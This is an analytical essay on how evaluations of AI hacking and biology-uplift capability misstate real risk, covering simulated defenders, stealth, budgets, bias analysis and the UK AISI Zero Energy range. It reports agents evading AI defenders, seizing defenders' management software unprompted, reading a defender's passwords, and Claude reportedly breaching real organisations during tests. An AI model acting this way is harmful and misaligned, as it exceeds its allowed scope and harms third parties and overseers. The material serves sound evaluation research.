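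A larger British exercise looked for flaws without carrying out whole attacks. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that teams from nine government organisations used AI to scan their public code for a month and found 407 weaknesses, for £13,000 in tokens. One critical flaw, in an old automated workflow that supported an important public service, would have let an outsider run commands on the machine behind it by posting a specially written comment. Simulated networks often lack neglected systems like this one. Not all 407 weaknesses would have allowed a break-in, because other protections already covered some of them.

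Models under test in 2026 also reached real outside systems, as CSIS reports, which limits how far simulation can be overstating their abilities.

### Written biology tests and laboratory work

The gap between a simplified test and the real task can be much larger outside computing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). CSIS describes another study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. The success rate rises by less than the odds. If 20% of people succeeded without AI (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% succeeded with it.

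The effect in a real laboratory was much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which novices with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish the whole workflow as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

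Novices in both the laboratory trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models don't explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from the number of tasks novices had to complete in sequence. In the laboratory, 69% of novices with AI completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of those without, but only about one in 20 in either group finished the core sequence of tasks.

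Much of the rest seems to come from choosing the wrong materials rather than from a lack of practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) used participants' notebooks and chat records to follow the 77 novices with AI through one task that combined choices made on a computer with work by hand. Of these, 60 requested materials, 33 used the right ones, 29 also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. So 27 people chose the wrong materials, more than the 17 who failed after getting both choices right.

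The models had often given incorrect advice about those choices, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Current models may therefore help more than the trial's result suggests. Even with better advice, though, some of the 27 might have failed later at the practical work.

The laboratory was also a simplified target, because it came with equipment and supplies and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. A novice working alone would have to obtain the materials and connect the tasks himself, so the trial may overstate what he could achieve. It may also understate how much AI could help him, because many participants were still learning to use it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026),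 adds that it can take months for others to build tools that make a model more useful, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

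## Tests without defenders

Most simulated targets have no one trying to stop the attack. In mid-2026, AISI's ranges still had neither human defenders nor defensive software. How much easier this makes the attack than a real one depends on which defences the real victim has.

### What defences cost an attacker

Fixed security settings, such as strong passwords, up-to-date software and barriers between parts of a network, are in place before an attack begins and don't react to it. They close off routes, so the attacker has to use more time and tokens to find another way in. But a failed attempt has no further consequences, and the attacker can try again.

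Automated protection software watches for suspicious activity and reacts according to rules. It may block an address after several wrong passwords, or shut down a program that behaves like known malware. Each suspicious action is therefore risky for an attacker, even if no human looks at the alert.

An active defender can work out what an intruder is doing and undo it, for example by changing a stolen password or disconnecting a machine that the intruder took hours to reach. An attacker who has been noticed therefore has limited time. Defenders can also set up decoy machines. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an attacker may spend much of a limited budget on decoys, although an AI agent that recognises a decoy can avoid it.

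These categories overlap in practice, because an active defender often starts by tightening the fixed settings. An experiment that adds a defender may therefore measure the effect of tighter settings as well as that of a live response.

### When alarms have no consequences

Guessing thousands of passwords or scanning every machine on a network is fast and often works, but it also sets off alarms. Suppose a method works with probability $p$ if nobody interferes, and a defender notices and stops it with probability $c$. Its success rate against that defender is

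$$p \times (1 - c)$$

In a hypothetical example, a noisy method works 90% of the time on an undefended network, but a defender would stop it 80% of the time. A quiet method works 50% of the time, and the defender would stop it 10% of the time. The noisy method succeeds more often without a defender (90% versus 50%) but less often with one (18% versus 45%).

An agent with no reason to avoid alarms will choose the noisy method, and its score of 90% will greatly overstate what anyone could achieve against the defender. If the testers then add the defender and the agent keeps using the noisy method, its score of 18% will understate the 45% that a careful attacker could achieve. Adding a defender to a test can replace an overstatement with an understatement unless the testers also get the agent to adapt.

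### Switching on built-in controls

The cleanest experiment of this kind tested fixed security settings. In *CyberPersistBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether agents that already had limited access to a computer could keep that access after the owner cancelled the original password or restarted the machine. They ran five models on the same 128 tasks with certain security controls off and then on, including checks that software carried a valid signature and rules about which programs the system would accept.

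| Model | Controls off | Controls on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 40.6% | 10.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% |

Chance can't explain drops this large. Sol's success rate fell by 27 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 38 even if the two sets of results are treated as coming from different tasks. Every model lost between 67% and 74% of its successes, so on these tasks a test without the controls would have overstated the models' success against a protected computer by a factor of three or four, though it would have ranked them in nearly the same order.

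The scores are also generous, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Sol's success rate on a single attempt with the controls on was therefore between 4.4% and 13.3%.

These controls are fixed settings, although Chen and colleagues call them "active defenses". Nobody was watching the agents, and a blocked command had no consequence beyond failing. The results are therefore good evidence about well-configured computers but no evidence about security teams.

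### Adding an AI defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) describes a more ambitious test, in which a second AI agent defended the network during the attack. The researchers came from the University of Naples and two companies with an interest in the subject. Alias Robotics develops AI defenders as well as its hacking scaffold, and CYBER RANGES supplies simulated networks for security exercises. In all the defended runs, Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker, and the defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics.

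The headline success rates for attackers are 41–100% on undefended ranges and 0–55% against AI defenders, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The 41% is the share of hidden flags that Opus 4.6 found across eight networks, only two of which the researchers also tested with defenders. The 55% appears to come from a different network, where the attacker took over 11 machines without a defender and 6 with one.

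The two networks tested both ways allow a clearer comparison. Each attack lasted an hour, and the table shows how many flags the attacker captured.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one machine | Defenders on every machine | One defender controlling all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

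A defender on a single machine made little or no difference on the larger network, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weakness. The attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags, which is above the advertised range of 0–55%.

The defenders that stopped the attack completely did so mainly by changing settings before it got going. On the smaller network, the central defender secured all six machines within three minutes, while the undefended attack took 29 minutes to capture its first flag. On the larger network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A company that did this would keep intruders out, but it would also have to stop operating. A fairer test would deduct points from the defender for every service that stopped working.

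The researchers then used two more realistic ranges from CYBER RANGES, one imitating a technology company and the other a military exercise involving a healthcare provider and a government agency. Here the defender got a 30-minute head start, a map of the network and the administrators' passwords.

| Range | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 11 machines in 4 hours | 6 machines in 12 hours | 11 machines in 5 hours |
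| Military | 16 machines in about 48 hours | none in 7 hours | none in 5 hours |

On the enterprise range, the attacker beat both defenders. Opus 4.6 changed the staff's passwords but left the default passwords on its own monitoring software, where the attacker found a record of the new ones. The smaller defender locked itself out after four hours. Opus 4.6 seems to have slowed the attack, but the fall from 11 machines taken over to 6 is weak evidence. Each condition had only one or two runs, and an earlier undefended attack had also taken over only 6 machines, partly because some of the workstations crashed.

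The military result looks more impressive than it is, because the undefended attacker took over its 16 machines across several sessions totalling about 48 hours. It had taken over only three after the first four hours, so a fair comparison is three machines to none, rather than 16 to none. Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, the study's best example of a live response working. But the attacker also made no progress against alias2-mini, which never detected the attack and put its firewall rules on the wrong computer. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which were part of the range from the start, had stopped the attacker.

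The commercial interest is a further reason for caution. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the 0–55% result to promote the company's automated defender but omits the runs in which the defender made no difference, which the paper itself reports in detail.

### Twenty attacks on the same two networks

In June, some of the same researchers used the enterprise and military ranges again. For *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told Opus 4.6 to imitate each of five well-known hacking groups, such as North Korea's Lazarus Group, against each of the two defenders on each range. All 10 attacks on the enterprise range led to compromise, and none of the 10 on the military range did. Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES again took part, although the paper declares no competing interests.

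Two attacks make the split slightly less clear. In one enterprise attack, the defender confined the intruder to two machines at the edge of the network, which falls short of the study's definition of a compromise (three machines or control of the whole domain). In one military attack, the intruder took over two machines after the defender's session had ended.

Every run had a defender, so the study can't measure the effect of having one. It compares two networks with the same defenders, and Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone decided the outcome. The military range was divided into isolated sections, while an intruder on the enterprise range could move around easily. But the enterprise range also had default passwords on important systems, and the military range had stronger ones. With only two networks, the study can't separate the effect of layout from that of passwords.

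The military attacks may also have been too short. Each attacker had about five and a half hours, and the researchers argue that more time would have changed nothing because the agents were already repeating themselves. Yet the attack without defenders on the same range had reached full control only in a 22-hour session, after shorter sessions had failed to.

Detecting an attack made little difference to its outcome. The fastest detection on the enterprise range came after eight minutes, but the attacker still took over all 12 machines, including the defender's own. On the military range, one attacker was never detected and still took over nothing. The most effective defensive step was changing the default passwords on security software before the attack began. Opus 4.6 did this more often than alias2-mini and lost an average of 4.6 machines on the enterprise range, compared with 9.8 for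 alias2-mini. These findings suggest that a customer should fix its network before buying an automated defender, and they are more credible because that conclusion is commercially inconvenient.

Together, the three studies show that good security settings can defeat many of the attacks that succeed on an easy range. None isolates the effect of a defender's live response. To do that, researchers would have to run two sets of attacks on the same network, with the same security settings, and let a defender respond during only one set.

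### Could the agents have been quieter?

The attackers in these studies made a lot of noise. On the enterprise range in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defender counted 6,192 password guesses. In the military attacks in *Synthetic APTs*, some agents made more than 50,000. If a skilled human using the same model could have achieved more with less noise, the results against defenders understate the danger.

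*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measured how often agents solve tasks discreetly when their instructions don't mention stealth. It tested eight models on 14 tasks based on mistakes AI agents had made in real security work, such as deleting a customer's data to prove they could. Each task had a discreet solution and a reckless one. The agents solved 68% of the tasks, 44% discreetly and 24.5% recklessly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 53.8% discreetly.

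No defender took part, so nobody knows how many of the reckless solutions a real company would have noticed. A panel of three of the tested AI models judged the runs. The set-up also made it harder for agents to be patient, because the software cut off any command after 30 seconds, while some targets required an agent to wait 60 seconds after making too many requests.

These results show what the models did by default. If a model was never told to be quiet, its noisy behavior doesn't show that it can't be, just as running out of tokens doesn't show that a model lacks the skill. An attacker who cared about stealth would ask for it, and could also approve each command before the agent ran it.

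Some evidence suggests that instructing a model to be stealthy is not enough to make it so. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that Opus 4.6 was instructed to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic but was noisy anyway. The paper says its results therefore probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a real attacker. In *Synthetic APTs*, the agents imitated groups known for hiding their tracks but used none of the usual methods for doing so. However, in 8 of the 10 enterprise attacks, they took control of the defenders' own management software without being told to, which made their actions look like routine administration.

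Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and a single prompt is a weak way to elicit stealth. Testers could reward the agent for succeeding undetected over repeated attempts, or show it which of its actions had set off alarms. None of these studies did either, so they don't show how stealthy even Opus 4.6 could be.

The same doubt applies to the fixed controls in *CyberPersistBench*. Agents often mistook a refusal for an ordinary error and repeated the blocked command with small changes. A person watching the run might have told the agent to try something else. If better guidance never lowered the score and the controls never raised it, Sol's best achievable score with the controls on would be between the 13.3% it scored and the roughly 40% it scored with them off. A better prompt might also raise the score with the controls off, so the upper limit could be above 40%.

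### Choosing the defender and the victim

How far a score drops depends heavily on the defender the testers choose. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, protecting thirty machines instead of one on the same network cut the result from about 20 flags to none. Almost any model could look harmless against a brilliant defender, while the defence could look pointless if the defender is incompetent. A score against a defender is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers say what the defender knew, when it started and what it was allowed to break.

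A 30-minute warning is a large advantage that few real victims get. But an experienced human team would be unlikely to lock itself out of its own network, so the AI defenders could be stronger or weaker than a real security team. No study here compared them with one.

Many real organisations have nobody watching for intruders. Anthropic found evidence of this by accident when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests and discovered three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, had been enough. Callahan (2026) reports in *Claude Breached Production Systems Doing Exactly What CTF Training Taught It* that two of the three organisations never detected the intrusion themselves. These incidents show that undefended targets exist outside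 simulations, but three victims that Claude happened to reach are far too few to estimate how common such targets are, and they are weak evidence about banks or power companies.

An attacker who doesn't care whom he robs can look for such victims. Suppose that 30% of firms have nobody watching, that an agent succeeds against 60% of those, and that it never succeeds against the rest. Its success rate against a randomly chosen firm is

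$$0.3 \times 0.6 = 18\%$$

and the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is about 98%. A perfect defence at 70% of firms would barely inconvenience this attacker, although it would completely protect those firms. The figures are invented, and attempts may not be independent in practice, because a defender who notices one attack can warn others about it.

When an attacker has to break into one particular bank, the score against a strong defender matters most. Even then, a low score is reassuring only if the attacker can't keep trying, because at about $85 a run he could afford many failures. An active defender protects the bank partly by preventing repeated attempts.

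### Why testers now want defenders

Until recently, testers could reasonably leave out defenders because models failed even without them. Sperisen and colleagues concluded from RAND's comparison of people and agents that this has changed. In June 2026, they argued that tests on passive targets were close to saturation, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything, and that useful tests will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

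AISI had reached a similar view in April, saying that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Later results support its prediction. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing The Last Ones. AISI's Zero Energy range now has automated protection, but still no security team.

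Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with active defenders are more complex and expensive, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. These tests can also go wrong in new ways. During one run of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the two agents shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained the administrators' passwords, so the researchers had to put the agents on separate machines.

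*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that AI defenders would keep a test difficult because improvements in the models would help both sides equally. Its experiments don't test this, since only one model, Opus 4.6, attacked the defended networks. If attackers improve faster than defenders, a defended range will eventually become easy too. Sperisen and colleagues make the weaker point that AI may be helping defenders as well, and that a test with only an attacker leaves this out.

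Saturation makes an undefended range less useful for comparing the strongest models, but it doesn't make the results less accurate for victims without defenders. AISI can also still use the range to measure how quickly weaker models that anyone can download are catching up.

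## Errors in both directions at once

Most tests of dangerous capability have some features that raise the result and others that lower it. Counting the features on each side doesn't show whether the result is too high or too low overall, because one large error can outweigh several small ones, and one error can change the size of another.

Suppose an agent takes over a simulated network in 30% of runs. The testers limited its tokens and left out defenders, but they want to make a claim about an attacker with more money and a victim with a security team. They judge that the larger budget would multiply the success rate by between 1.5 and 2, and that the defenders would multiply it by between 0.3 and 0.6. All these figures are invented. The success rate in the target setting would then be at least

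$$0.30 \times 1.5 \times 0.3 = 13.5\%$$

and at most

$$0.30 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 36\%$$

The test could therefore overstate the attacker's success by 16.5 percentage points or understate it by 6. The testers know the direction of each error but not of the net error.

### Putting a range on each error

Epidemiologists often face this problem. A study of smoking and heart disease may lose touch with its sickest participants and rely on the others to be honest about how much they smoke. Epidemiologists use quantitative bias analysis to estimate how far such errors could have moved a result. They list the errors, write a formula that connects each one to the result, put a range on every quantity they don't know, and recalculate. Some ranges come from data, such as a comparison of what a few hundred people say about their smoking with their blood tests. The rest come from expert judgement.

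The simplest way for testers to correct a result is to use one best guess for each error. A fuller correction tries several combinations, including the extremes. Testers can also give every unknown quantity a probability distribution, draw values at random thousands of times and report the spread of the corrected results. In the invented example, if all values within each range are equally likely and the two multipliers are independent, about 95% of the corrected success rates lie between 15% and 33%. The test understates the attacker's success in only about 12% of the draws, so the testers could say that their result is probably too high.

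That conclusion depends heavily on the ranges. If the larger budget might multiply success by up to 3 instead of 2, the test understates the attacker's success in about 47% of the draws, nearly as often as it overstates it. Experts also tend to choose ranges that are too narrow, and the method can't correct for an error that nobody has thought of.

The method is more reliable for deciding what to measure next. If the testers learned that defenders multiply the success rate by exactly 0.45, the corrected rate would be between about 20% and 27%, so they would know that 30% was too high. If they instead learned that the larger budget multiplies the success rate by exactly 1.75, the corrected rate would be between about 16% and 32%, and they still wouldn't know whether 30% was too high or too low. If they have money for one more experiment, they should measure the effect of defenders.

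Some errors have an exact formula. Suppose the grading software records a share $s$ of the agent's real successes as passes and wrongly records a share $f$ of its failures as passes. If the recorded pass rate is $X$, the agent's real success rate in the test is

$$p = \frac{X - f}{s - f}$$

If the recorded rate is 30%, $s$ is between 80% and 100%, and $f$ is between 0 and 5%, then the real rate is between about 26% and 37.5%. Grading happens at the end of a test, so the testers should correct for grading errors before they apply the multipliers for budget and defenders. With all three corrections, the range for the attacker's success widens to between 12% and 45%.

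Random error can be larger than any of these. If the 30% came from three successes in ten runs, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. That is a more than ninefold range, while the ranges for budget and defenders together span less than a factor of three. In that case, the testers should do more runs before they worry about either bias.

### When errors interact

Multiplying success rates can give impossible results, since doubling a rate of 60% gives 120%. Multiplying the odds instead avoids this problem. A rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and doubling those gives 3 to 1, or 75%. But neither method can correct a score of zero, which even Mythos Preview would have received on The Last Ones with a cap of 10 million tokens.

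Multiplying is also valid only if a larger budget helps equally with and without defenders. The table shows an invented experiment in which the testers changed one condition at a time.

| | Usual budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| No defenders | 30% | 54% |
| Defenders | 15% | not tested |

The larger budget multiplied the success rate by 1.8 and the defenders multiplied it by 0.5. Applying both factors to the original 30% gives 27% for the untested combination, but the real figure could easily be different. If the defenders disconnect the agent within an hour, it can't use the extra tokens, and its success rate stays at 15%. If it uses the extra tokens to work slowly and avoid alarms, the rate might be 40%. The original 30% is too high in the first case and too low in the second, and only a test with both changes would show which case occurs.

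Changing one condition at a time measures the effect of that condition while everything else stays as it was in the test. Testers often want to know this, for instance when they suspect that a missing tool caused most of the failures. But the result can be badly misleading when an agent has two routes to its goal. Suppose one route depends on an old flaw and the other on a carelessly stored password. If testers repair only the flaw or remove only the password, the agent still succeeds by the other route. They would conclude that neither protection matters, although the two together would stop the attack.

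Averages can hide another kind of interaction, because weaknesses tend to occur together. Suppose half of all firms are neglected and half are well run. At the neglected firms, old machines double an agent's chance of success compared with a test range, and nobody is watching, so the multiplier for defenders is 1. At the well-run firms, better maintenance multiplies the agent's chance by 0.5 and defenders multiply it by 0.2. The average multipliers are 1.25 for maintenance and 0.6 for defenders, and their product is 0.75, which suggests that the test overstates success. But the combined multipliers are 2 at neglected firms and 0.1 at well-run ones, which average 1.05, so the test slightly understates success across all firms.

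### How AISI built and ran Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range has important errors in both directions. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. According to Help Net Security, the network has separate parts for ordinary office work, managing the computers and research. Each part has its own system for deciding who can log in and what they may do, so an intruder who takes over the office computers doesn't automatically control the research computers. The network also has a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that blocks known kinds of attack.

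AISI planted no route to the goal, and the NCSC found no complete route when it reviewed the design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

Each agent started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no passwords. It had to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password for the research computers. AISI told it the goal but not how to reach it. The agents had no internet access and no human help, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do in cyberattacks.

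AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models had solved the range in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
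|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | none |
| Median time to solve | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost to solve | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its slowest took nearly 59 hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*. The $50 covers only the model's tokens at OpenAI's public prices, not the computers that ran the network or the system that monitored the agents.

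Several headlines compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time needed to pass a test with the time needed to build it. The comparison doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human hacker. The typical run also took about three times as long as the fastest.

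The results surprised AISI. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The agents also used methods that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. When an attack on a well-protected service failed, they formed hypotheses about why, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

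Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network, though at the 95% level they are compatible with any long-run success rate above about 74%. They are weaker evidence about other networks. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test with simulated employees, according to Irregular, although it solved AISI's hardest range every time. The gap shows that a perfect score on one simulated network doesn't guarantee a perfect score on others. It doesn't show that CyScenarioBench is harder, because the two tests may have used different scaffolds and budgets.

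### Which features helped the agents and which hindered them

The table sorts the main features of Zero Energy by their likely effect on the result, compared with an attack on a well-run company.

| Feature | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No security team | Raises the result | Nobody disconnected the agent or undid its work |
| Router misconfiguration | Raises the result | The agent could reach internal systems without first taking over a machine exposed to outsiders |
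| A Windows protection switched off | Raises the result | Login details in a computer's memory were easier to steal |
| Patches from before September 2026 | Raises the result | Flaws repaired after that were still open |
| A single password hash as the goal | Raises the result | The agent didn't have to steal or damage anything |
| No internet access | Lowers the result | The agent couldn't download tools or read about recent flaws |
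| A simple scaffold | Lowers the result | A better one might have avoided wasted effort |
| A limited budget | Lowers the result | AISI would have stopped a slow run even if it was making progress |
| No human help | Lowers the result | Nobody corrected the agent when it was on the wrong track |
| A small network | Uncertain | There was less to search, but there were fewer ways in |
| No cloud services | Uncertain | There was less to understand, but there were fewer settings to get wrong |
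| No real users | Uncertain | Nobody changed anything during the attack, but there was nobody to deceive |

The table lists five features that raise the result, four that lower it and three that could do either. These counts don't indicate the net error, because some of the features may have had almost no effect.

The router misconfiguration probably made the start of the attack much easier. It let the agents disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services directly, whereas an outsider would normally have to break into an exposed machine first. AISI missed the error when it reviewed the range and plans to correct it in the next version. Until AISI repeats the test, nobody can say how many of the 23 successful runs would have failed without the misconfiguration.

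The Windows protection is Credential Guard, which keeps certain login details in a separate, better protected area of a computer's memory. Help Net Security reports that AISI turned it off because it didn't work well on simulated computers running inside other simulated computers. Credential Guard doesn't protect the main password database on the server that controls a Windows network. So turning it off would have made a large difference if the agents relied on login details from memory, but little or none if they got the hash another way.

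The older patches and the lack of internet access may partly cancel each other out. A criminal attacking this network in November could have looked up flaws that software makers had disclosed since September, and perhaps downloaded a working exploit. GPT-6 Astra couldn't look them up, and OpenAI had finished collecting the model's training data by June, so it would have had to discover those flaws itself. The old patches therefore helped it much less than they would help a criminal. Because they would have helped it more if AISI had allowed internet access, testers can't measure the effect of each feature separately and add the results.

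Testing every combination of the 12 features, with each one switched on or off, would take 4,096 versions of the range. Ten runs of each at $168 would cost about $6.9 million in tokens. Changing one feature at a time would cost about $20,000 but would miss interactions between features. A sensible compromise is to test one feature at a time, then add combinations that testers have a specific reason to suspect of interacting, such as new patches and internet access.

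### What a perfect score hides

The Astra models' success rate on Zero Energy was 100%, so better scaffolds, internet access and human help couldn't have raised it, although they might have made the attacks faster and cheaper. A long-run rate of 100% can overstate how often an attacker would succeed, but it can't understate it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero is either accurate or too low, and Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) notes AISI's caution that this model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

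A perfect score can also hide the effect of a protection. If AISI switched Credential Guard back on and GPT-6.2 Astra again succeeded in all 12 runs, the protection might still have doubled the time the attack took. Testers should therefore compare times and costs as well as success rates.

Time matters especially when the victim has a security team. Suppose a team always disconnects an intruder a fixed number of hours after the attack begins, and the intruder can't return. A team that did this within five hours would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. A team that needed 15.4 hours would have stopped about half, and one that needed 60 hours would have stopped none. The multiplier for defenders could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how quickly the team responds.

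These figures are a simplification, because the agents had no reason to hurry or hide. But they show how an improvement could matter in a real attack even when a model's score is already perfect. If a better scaffold halved the time of every run, the fastest would take 2 hours and 39 minutes, and the five-hour team could no longer count on stopping them all. The same defenders would also stop more of a slower model's runs. The 15.4-hour team would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, whose median time was 42.6 hours, even though both Astra models scored 100% without defenders.

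### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI called its findings a conservative estimate as well as a floor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute as saying that the models' new behaviour had led it to believe their capabilities probably exceed what it had reported. AISI's reading is reasonable for the models' underlying ability, because an agent that invents and tests its own methods may well be able to attack harder networks than this one.

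The findings also give a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve in one kind of real attack. In this case, the attacker already has about as much internal access as the router error gave the agents, and the victim has a similar network, similar patches and no security team. Such an attacker could add internet access, a better scaffold and their own judgement, so they should do at least as well as AISI's agents and might be faster.

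An attacker who starts outside the same network might achieve less than the findings show, because he would first need to get in, a step that the misconfiguration let the agents skip. The usual ways in are also hard to study on a range without people. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, an article about the NCSC's annual report, says that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, an attack on a remote service, a deceptive message, or the misuse of a valid account. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no stolen account for the agent to use. A real outsider might find these routes easier than anything on the range, or might fail to get in at all.

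However, many attackers do start with a foothold. According to ITPro, the NCSC's early warning service told 8,500 organisations in a year that they might have been compromised. Some of those warnings will have been wrong, and few of the intruders can have had exactly the same access as the agents. But the number suggests that starting a test inside the network reflects a common situation, even though AISI arrived at it by mistake.

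### The NCSC's cautions

The NCSC published its own response to the same findings, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh, who wrote it, cautioned that the findings don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

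Both warnings concern a well-defended victim such as a large bank. Zero Energy could greatly overstate the models' success against such a target, because a bank has people who respond to alarms and may have newer patches and more of the Windows protections. The experiments with AI defenders used an older attacking model, so they can't provide a reliable multiplier for the Astra models.

Haigh had noted that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, Haigh considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That claim concerns companies with weak passwords, forgotten machines and nobody monitoring the network, which are different targets from the simulated one. Zero Energy may understate how quickly and cheaply the models could break into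 such a company.

The evidence for this claim is indirect, since AISI didn't test the models on a sample of real companies. The size and clutter of a real network might also slow an agent down. But the claim requires only that some companies be vulnerable, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which company he attacks.

AISI also accepts that important barriers separate a controlled test from a real attack. Mathur reports that the institute said an attacker would still have to gain initial access and avoid or outpace any security team watching.

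People could still disagree about whether the test network was "hardened". AISI regards its results as support for OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk classification. According to Thesis9, one criterion for that level is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Zero Energy had many strong protections and no planted route. A critic could reply that a network with a faulty router, one protection switched off and no security team isn't fully hardened, and that the agents didn't have to carry out the beginning of the attack in the usual way. The Critical rating doesn't depend on this test alone, but a repeat with the router corrected would support it much more strongly.

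### Disabled safeguards

AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how often a member of the public could carry out the same attack. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for riskier cybersecurity help. A version that refuses less often is available only to approved security users, and OpenAI monitors how they use it.

The safeguards don't belong in the table of features that raise or lower the result, because they affect who can use the model's abilities rather than what those abilities are. Leaving them on would have hidden some of the models' ability, because the models would have refused some tasks they could do.

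A developer can estimate the risk from ordinary accounts by separately measuring how often attackers get past the safeguards and how often the model succeeds once they do, then multiplying the two rates. The result is only an approximation, because an attacker may get help with harmless-looking steps but lose it at the one step that matters, or may use a weaker model without safeguards for that step.

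The distinction is also temporary. Help Net Security reports Haigh's estimate, based on AISI's work, that models with freely available weights are four to six months behind the leading ones. He expects open models with abilities like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. Astra came out in September 2026, so a four-to-six-month lag would put an open model at its level between January and March 2027. People who download such a model can remove its safeguards, so a test with the safeguards switched off would be the realistic one for them.

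## Which errors undermine a claim that a model is not dangerous

When a model fails a dangerous-capability test, its developer may want to conclude that it can't do the dangerous thing at all. In engineering, a safety case is a complete argument that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds for AI. The simplest is the inability argument, which holds that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) said that early safety cases would probably rely on inability arguments.

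### The premises of an inability argument

An inability argument based on a simulated attack needs four premises:

- The test was no harder than the real attack.
- The agent was as strong as any that a relevant attacker could build.
- The agent failed often enough to rule out bad luck.
- Nothing will make the agent stronger before the next test.

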